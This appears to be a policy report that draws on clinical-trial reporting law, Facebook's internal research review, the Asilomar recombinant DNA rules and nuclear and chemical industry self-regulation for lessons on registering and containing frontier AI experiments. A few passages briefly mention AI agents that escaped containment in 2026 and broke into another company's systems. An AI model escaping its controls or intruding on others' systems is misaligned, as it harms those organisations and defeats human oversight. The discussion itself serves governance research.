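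Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured compliance in the early years, using an algorithm to pick out trials that the law probably covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied the first trials due to report results under the detailed rules, which made it much easier to tell which trials the law covered. The FDA published its own internal estimate in 2026.

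| Measured by | Trials | Results posted on time | Results posted at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA | Trials very likely covered and past their deadline in 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

Some of the apparent progress comes from better counting. When Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that 45 per cent of the industry-funded trials hadn't been required to report. George Tidmarsh, who later became director of the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a direct comparison of reporting before and after the 2017 rules. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, he says that reporting improved, especially for trials funded by the NIH. But DeVito and colleagues found no further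 gain in on-time reporting after July 2018, and by 2022 the share of trials reported on time was about 37.5 per cent.

Companies complied better than universities. In the early years they reported 17 per cent of their trials on time, against 8.1 per cent for the NIH and 5.7 per cent for other funders, according to Duke Health, where several of the study's researchers worked. DeVito and colleagues found that in 2019 a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor outside industry and government, after adjusting for other differences. Government sponsors did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of their trials on time. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

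The FDA has hardly used its penalties in practice. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). As of July, the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties showed no fine against any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. When only four sponsors had received a notice, UCLA Anderson Review cited an Oxford team's calculation that the FDA could already have imposed at least $37.43 billion in fines.

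The FDA refused a formal petition from campaigners to start fining sponsors for unreported results, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On 30 March 2026, it tried reminders again, writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, the campaign group TranspariMED says it expects the reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar ones have worked in Europe. TranspariMED had proposed the idea, so it isn't a neutral judge. Christopher Morten, a law professor who was behind the petition, worries that the effort may prove "more symbolic than substantive".

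### Why editors did better than the FDA

Researchers needed publication, which the editors could withhold. A paper in a leading journal can make an academic's career, and it helps a company persuade doctors to prescribe its drug. The editors also announced their rule together, so an author they turned away couldn't simply go to another journal of the same rank.

The rule's best feature was that it required companies to register a trial before enrolling any patients. Suppose a company starts ten trials and expects three to succeed, but can't tell which three. To publish those three in a good journal, it has to register all ten. The seven disappointing trials then remain in a public registry without results, where anyone can count them. If the company waited for the results before deciding which trials to register, it would be too late to publish the successes in those journals.

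The rule was also easy to enforce. An editor only had to look up an entry and compare two dates, and the author faced the consequences of any failure. The FDA has a much harder job. TranspariMED blames a badly written law that makes staff search each trial's files to find out whether it is covered. The FDA estimates that 29.6 per cent of results are missing, but an independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5 per cent. A law on AI experiments could avoid this problem by defining the experiments it covers so that the registry entry shows whether a result is due.

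The editors relied on a registry that Congress had ordered in a 1997 law and the government funded. The law set no consequence for failing to register a trial, and the editors supplied one.

Most sponsors eventually reported results under the 2007 law, even though nobody expected to be fined for failing to. DeVito and colleagues found that reporting rose sharply as a trial's deadline approached, particularly in industry, which suggests that a clear legal deadline has some effect by itself. Large companies have departments whose job is to meet such deadlines. They also need the FDA's goodwill, and must certify that they have met the registry's requirements when they apply to sell a drug. Among the trials behind one group of drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, sponsors had posted results for every trial the law covered, compared with 10 per cent of those that predated it.

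The duty to report results is weaker when a sponsor wants nothing more from the regulator. In *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, Fagan distinguishes companies that hide bad news about a valuable drug from academics who have run out of money and staff. Posting results can take 40 hours or more, and academics get no credit for a failed trial. Fagan would fine the companies but pay the academics $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete report. Wicks and Clissold, who advise sponsors, also blame most failures to report on missed deadlines and staff turnover. But FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

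Frontier developers are much more like the companies than the academics. There are few of them, they employ plenty of lawyers, and writing up a test costs very little compared with training a model. If they withheld results, it would most likely be because the results were embarrassing or commercially useful. Fines should work best in those cases, provided someone imposes them.

### Facebook's experiment on its users

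Research-ethics law in the US mostly covers work that the federal government funds or the FDA regulates. A technology company experimenting on its own customers usually falls outside that law, as Facebook did in January 2012. For one week, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether moods spread between friends. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negatively, by about one word in a thousand.

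Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the study in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The public was furious that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them. The company had relied on its general terms of use for consent. Cornell University, where two of the three had worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

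The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, normally expected authors to follow the federal ethics rules. It published an expression of concern but let the paper stand, noting that Facebook, as a private company, hadn't been obliged to follow them. This time an editor could have refused the paper and didn't. Refusal might not have protected anyone, though, because Facebook didn't need the paper, and without it users would probably never have heard of the experiment. Other companies could easily have concluded that Facebook's mistake was publishing the results.

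In October 2014, Facebook announced that an internal panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff would review research proposals on sensitive subjects, such as emotions, or on particular groups of people. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, wrote in a law journal in 2016 that managers trained in research ethics screened proposals and passed the difficult ones to a small standing group, which could consult outside experts.

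The review process was a real change for Facebook, which had no legal duty to review its experiments. But it fell well short of an ethics board under federal rules, which must have at least one member from outside the institution. Facebook chose the reviewers and could change the process at any time. It didn't publish a list of the experiments they considered or say how many they rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether they ever stopped an experiment the company badly wanted to run.

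For experiments around the 2020 US election, Facebook invited outside academics to help design the research, asked participants for consent and had the teams register their plans. It also gave up the right to block findings it disliked. Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed as its observer, judged the work rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Facebook controlled the data and decided whether the project would happen at all. METR and Apollo Research now depend on AI developers' permission in much the same way.

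In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal research on the harm its products might do to teenagers. In 2025, *The Washington Post* reported allegations by current and former staff that the company, now called Meta, had responded to the leak by bringing lawyers into sensitive research and encouraging vaguer wording. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. If the allegations are right, a process for protecting the company was now operating alongside the one for protecting users. An internal reviewer is badly placed to resist this, because the same managers oversee both processes.

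### Who could refuse an AI developer?

Scientific journals would be weak gatekeepers for AI experiments. Frontier developers announce most of their models and safety tests on their own websites, and the Facebook case suggests that stricter journal rules would mainly lead them to publish less. An effective gatekeeper would have to control something developers need and require registration before anyone knew the test's results.

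Business customers and governments could do this when they buy models. A bank, for example, could refuse any model unless the developer had registered its hazardous tests before running them. The timing would help buyers as it helped the editors, because developers don't know at the start which models will be good enough to sell and would have to register tests on the failures too. This would extend buyers' influence to internal experiments, which a registry of finished models doesn't cover. But thousands of buyers would find it harder to act together than a dozen editors did, and a buyer who wants the best model may not be willing to turn it down.

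Companies that rent out computing power could require developers to register large training runs before starting them. They could not require this of developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, and the rule would miss the many dangerous tests that need few chips.

Outside evaluators look most like the journal editors. They are few, they know one another, and developers want evaluators' names on safety assessments, particularly now that six companies have promised the White House third-party evaluation. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce could jointly announce that from a certain date they will assess a model only if the developer registered in advance any tests it ran with reduced safeguards. Unlike a journal editor, an evaluator working inside the company could also notice an unregistered test in the logs.

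Evaluators have less leverage than a leading journal, which receives far more papers than it can print and loses nothing by rejecting one. Only a few developers could host an evaluator, and METR has admitted worrying that a harsh report might make other developers less willing to invite anyone in. A developer that disliked the new condition could also look for a more lenient evaluator, and the White House commitment doesn't appear to prevent this. The evaluators' threat would be much more credible if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer accepted assessments only from evaluators that applied the rule.

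A lawsuit could also start the process, as Spitzer's did. California is suing OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance law, much as New York sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud when no statute required the company to publish its trial results. A settlement could require OpenAI to list all its hazardous tests and post the results. It would bind only OpenAI, but rival drug companies set up their own registers within months of GlaxoSmithKline's 2004 settlement.

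Whoever asks AI developers to register their experiments will need a registry for them to use. In 2004, medical journal editors could send researchers to a public registry that had been running for four years. New York's new register lists AI developers but not their experiments, so a developer that wanted to register a hacking test would have no equivalent place to do it.

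## Did biologists contain risky experiments before they were required to?

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments although no law or funder required it. They kept to the pause for seven months, then replaced it with containment rules they had written themselves. By the spring of 1976 those rules were losing their force, and the NIH, which paid for most of the research, made a stricter version a condition of its grants. This condition did not bind private companies. Most seem to have complied anyway, but containment cost them little and Congress was considering bills that would have forced them to comply.

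### The 1974 pause

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells behave like tumour cells. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and in most biology laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the work because he couldn't be certain he and his staff were safe.

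*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated a danger and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had recently put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, so the request covered their own work.

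Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed". That claim is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories. Still, the field was small, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results without rivals noticing.

### Four levels of containment

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says they agreed that researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design and match it to the estimated risk. Researchers should 
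start with strict precautions and relax them as they learned more.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that produces droplets |
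| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria rigorously tested for their inability to spread |

Some experiments were to wait until better containment existed. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

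The meeting's most original idea was to build containment into the organism by breeding strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Biologists already had graded precautions for dangerous microbes, and Anthropic later modeled its AI safety levels on those precautions.

Not everyone at Asilomar was focused on the danger. Capron, a participant, told Michigan Public (2025) that most of them were "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The rules they produced carried no penalties, and Berg and colleagues could only urge individual scientists to follow them until national authorities wrote their own.

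### The NIH attaches conditions to its money

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept four levels of physical containment, renamed P1 to P4, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as the NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Fredrickson, the agency's director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he couldn't wait any longer because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" and critics in several towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research locally. He had reason to make his guidelines sound necessary, but he was not keen on regulation and later hoped that Congress would leave the subject alone. If he was right, purely voluntary containment began to fail within about 16 months of the Asilomar meeting.

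The NIH guidelines weren't law and at first bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the NIH could suspend or end its funding of a project that violated the guidelines, or of every project at the institution. Universities therefore had a strong reason to make sure every laboratory complied.

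At first, a local biosafety committee and the NIH both had to review every permitted experiment before it began. In at least one case, an applicant failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A member of the NIH's advisory committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the application.

Even so, compliance was imperfect. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that among young researchers it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By 1981, the NIH knew of three violations, none of which had endangered anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment would not conclude much from so few violations, since researchers might have been obeying the rules or violations might have gone undetected.

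### What companies did

Companies were reluctant at first. About 30 industry representatives met Fredrickson in June 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines, and hesitated to commit themselves, mainly because they feared for their trade secrets. The government could not compel them, so it tried incentives. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes an offer to process a company's patent application faster if the company certified that it followed the guidelines, at least in part. The government suspended the offer within months.

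In January 1980, the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to its recombinant DNA guidelines. Companies could register their experiments and biosafety committees with the NIH, which promised to protect confidential information. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Companies also asked for permission to exceed the guidelines' 10-litre limit when they wanted to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, although no law required it. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) reported that most industries had chosen to comply.

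This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a compliance rate. Neither Talbot nor Johnson gives the number of companies doing such work, and the NIH had little opportunity to find violations. It could visit a factory to gather information, but not to enforce anything. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but noted that they would have faced no penalty for doing so.

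In May 1979, the NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the guidelines compulsory for everyone, but the cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, kept them voluntary for industry. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was approving projects it had no authority over. Her objection also applies to an AI evaluator who endorses a developer's tests but can't stop them.

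Companies had good reasons to comply anyway. Drug makers already needed much of the equipment to keep their products uncontaminated. If a microbe escaped and hurt someone, a court would probably judge the company against the NIH guidelines. Most companies also wanted to avoid a law. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that companies that entered the field later, and had not lived through the period when a law seemed inevitable, might take shortcuts to catch up.

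The rules delayed some companies. For example, two European groups gained a lead of about a year while the US prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. But a company can bear a delay in one line of research much more easily than a halt to its main product.

### Bills in Congress and a law in Cambridge

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment. None reached the floor of either house. A milder bill in 1980 would have required private companies to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, a requirement similar to a registry of AI experiments. Congress didn't act on that bill either.

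The bills failed partly because the research had come to seem less dangerous, and partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. That February, the NIH had invited leading researchers to read passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson recalls that they soon stopped being indifferent. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it after biologists, including Norton Zinder, campaigned against it. Zinder had signed the 1974 letter asking for the pause.

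Local governments had more success. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a special laboratory, voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium lasted about six months. Meanwhile, a board of residents who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

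The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned those recommendations into law for everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiment and required laboratories to report unusual illnesses among their staff. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that in 1981 the council extended the ordinance to commercial production, with annual inspections and an enforcement staff that the companies had to fund. New York State, Maryland and several towns also made the guidelines binding.

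Compliance was voluntary for companies in Cambridge only until February 1977, when the city's ordinance made it mandatory, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law. The ordinance doesn't seem to have driven the industry away, since Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Self-government or a way to avoid a law?

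Admirers of Asilomar see it as successful self-government. Scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, paused their research, and wrote rules that let it continue. They relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. By 1981, researchers could do about 85 per cent of the permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* calls the meeting an unprecedented act of professional self-governance.

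A less flattering view is that scientists acted to keep control of the subject. The organisers at Asilomar confined the meeting to technical safety and excluded the question of whether to do the research at all. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who attended recalls that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a microbe escaped and did harm. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

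Both accounts are partly right, but they apply to different years. In July 1974 there was no bill to avert, and the signatories gave up experiments of their own. By 1977 there were many bills, and scientists who wanted to defeat them could point to the NIH guidelines as proof that a law was unnecessary. In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, co-wrote a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the penalties. The NIH's advisers rejected the proposal, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

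Recombinant DNA also turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so nobody found out whether biologists would have kept to strict containment for decades if the experiments had been both dangerous and profitable.

### Influenza, synthetic DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have tried voluntary restraint several times since. In late 2011, the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. They extended it to a year, until governments had clarified their rules. The pause required little sacrifice in one respect, because the two teams had already done the experiments that caused the outcry, and they published the results later in 2012.

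The next pause came from the government. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House announced in October 2014 that it would not fund new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted about 20 projects it was already funding and later exempted about half of them. The rest waited up to three years, until a new review system replaced the pause in December 2017. The restraint lasted because the funder decided when it would end.

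Companies that make DNA to order resemble AI developers more closely, because they compete for customers rather than rely on grants. In 2009, five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members compare each order with the genes of dangerous microbes and toxins, and check who the customer is. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

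Screening takes staff time, because an expert must check each suspicious match, and members sometimes lose the order. This burden has grown relative to the price of DNA, which has fallen steeply since 2009. A company outside the consortium can skip screening and deliver faster or more cheaply, and a customer with bad intentions would naturally go there. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT, including Kevin Esvelt, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them, including members of the consortium.

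American officials tried to deal with the non-members through a 2024 policy that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a revision of the policy in May 2025, shortly after the requirement was due to start.

The latest call concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create such cells, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the cells would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. Most biologists have had to give up almost nothing so far, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium yet and no company was waiting to sell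 one.

| Restraint | Who could enforce it | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Nobody formally | Some delayed experiments | Seven months |
| NIH guidelines, for grant holders | The NIH, by cutting off money | Facilities, paperwork and delay | In force since 1976, but much relaxed |
| NIH guidelines, for companies | Nobody nationally; Cambridge and a few other places | Small for most drug makers | Years, with few checks |
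| Influenza pause, 2012 | Nobody formally | One year's delay to a narrow set of experiments | One year |
| US funding pause, 2014 | The government, as funder | Up to three years for the affected projects | Three years |
| DNA screening, 2009 | Nobody by law | Staff time and lost orders, for members only | Still going |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Funders, if they agree | Very little yet | Too early to tell |

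Biologists twice stopped work already under way without an outside body enforcing the pause, in 1974 and 2012, and each pause lasted a year or less. DNA companies have kept up their screening for much longer, but they can continue doing business while they screen.

### How similar are AI developers?

In a case study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace considers the field's size and commercial involvement alongside the risks of lawsuits and legislation. Size is the easiest condition for AI to meet, since there are far fewer frontier developers than there were laboratories that could use recombinant DNA by the late 1970s. Their leaders could meet in one room, as some did at the White House in September. But an agreement among them wouldn't cover the many other people who can run small capability tests.

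AI has no funder equivalent to the NIH. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while the American government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion. A threat to withdraw government research grants would therefore put little pressure on OpenAI or Google. The government has more influence over them as a customer and lawmaker.

Commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* points out that a few powerful companies drive generative AI, and that they tend to be secretive and release flawed products to keep up with rivals. The biologists of 1974 also competed, but for discoveries, jobs and grants. They published their results, so colleagues could see what they had been doing, whereas AI developers can keep an experiment secret indefinitely.

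An attempt to copy the 1974 pause has failed. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* compares the two appeals and reports more than 30,000 signatures for the newer one. Berg's 1974 letter had eleven, but several signatories were about to do the experiments themselves. Very few of the 2023 signatories could have halted a training run at a leading laboratory. No leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI four months later.

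Berg and his colleagues stopped their experiments before asking governments for rules. Executives of frontier AI developers have since signed a call for guardrails, but Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* calls this ambiguous, since the executives may understand the danger better than anyone or may be passing the problem to governments while they keep racing.

Biologists were also protecting themselves. An escaped microbe would probably have first infected the researcher handling it, the risk that worried Berg about his own experiment. When OpenAI's agents escaped, they broke into another company's systems, and no one on the test team was in physical danger.

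AI developers could still adopt containment voluntarily. Drug makers had commercial rivals and no funder who could veto their experiments, yet they appear to have followed the NIH guidelines. This fits the race models' prediction that AI developers will accept containment if it hardly slows them down. But the biologists' record gives little reason to expect that AI developers would keep to a long pause for more than a year without an enforcer.

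## When has self-regulation worked in hazardous industries?

American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and airlines have run safety programmes that go further than the law requires. The nuclear programme probably made reactors safer, but it had the backing of a regulator that could shut them down. The chemical programme had no independent checks on its members for roughly its first 15 years, and in that time it seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Airlines and pilots report large numbers of mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, mainly because the law protects them when they do.

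### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards, on top of stricter government rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, explains how INPO changed the industry. The utilities had largely worked independently before the accident, but afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them.

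The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people five or six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they inspected.

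INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5, and the public never saw the grades. Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

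Low grades also cost operators money. Nuclear operators insure their own plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less to insure the sites with the best INPO grades. It required operators to belong to INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight. No operator ever left INPO, but if one had, the insurer's board would have quickly discussed ending its cover. The company provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so an operator that lost its cover would have struggled to find another insurer.

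The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, carried out its own inspections. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and warned them about serious problems at particular plants.

Over three decades, the nuclear industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of its 1980s level. The National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979 and there were no utilities outside INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too trustingly and has asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

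### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that standards were slipping at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. The National Commission writes that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for over a year. INPO sent letters, made extra visits and met the chief executive privately. In October 1986, INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping in the control room.

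Philadelphia Electric at first refused to let INPO read the records of its internal investigation, according to a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, that Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf. The company gave way in December 1987, after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the relevant facts. The records showed worse conduct than managers had admitted. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights on duty, and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

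INPO criticised the plant's managers privately for three years, but they didn't want to hear it and didn't change. The National Commission reports that after the NRC closed the plant, INPO's criticism helped to force out several top executives, and other utilities then took INPO much more seriously. An embedded assessor who criticises an AI developer today is in the position INPO was in before March 1987, except that no agency is likely to order the experiment to stop.

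### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association made a safety programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that citizens and government consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

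Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures, not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could decide by how much and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the first decade.

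*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories above a certain size must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

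Companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After the programme started, companies outside it sped up their yearly reductions in toxic emissions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suspect that membership made good and bad companies look alike, so a bad one could join and feel less pressure to improve.

The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which compares plants with others in the same line of business. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no visible effect on pollution than that it made pollution worse.

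Companies choose whether to join the programme, so members may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their pollution. To make a fairer comparison, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used facts about a company's other plants. If strict air rules already force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, but those rules don't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana linked to joining is then more likely to be an effect of the programme.

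In an early version of the analysis, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants, and in several variants their air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent worse. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, which would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, but the size of the estimate depends on the method, which assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another.

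The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. Even that smaller reduction would save the industry's plants and neighbours $180 million a year.

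Companies probably took the accident codes more seriously because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on outsiders. Good advice may be enough when a company would gain from preventing accidents, but a company that would gain little from cutting its emissions has to be forced to do it. AI containment failures fall between the two. The agents that escaped in 2026 mostly harmed other organisations, as pollution does, but the escapes also embarrassed the developers once the public found out, much as an explosion would.

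### What outside certification changed

Quality Digest reports that by 2002 only 25 per cent of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond regulation, down from 87 per cent in 1988, and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The trade association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005.

Two later studies found no benefit from third-party certification, which should have fixed the most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit,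 and certification had been compulsory for only about six of the years they covered.

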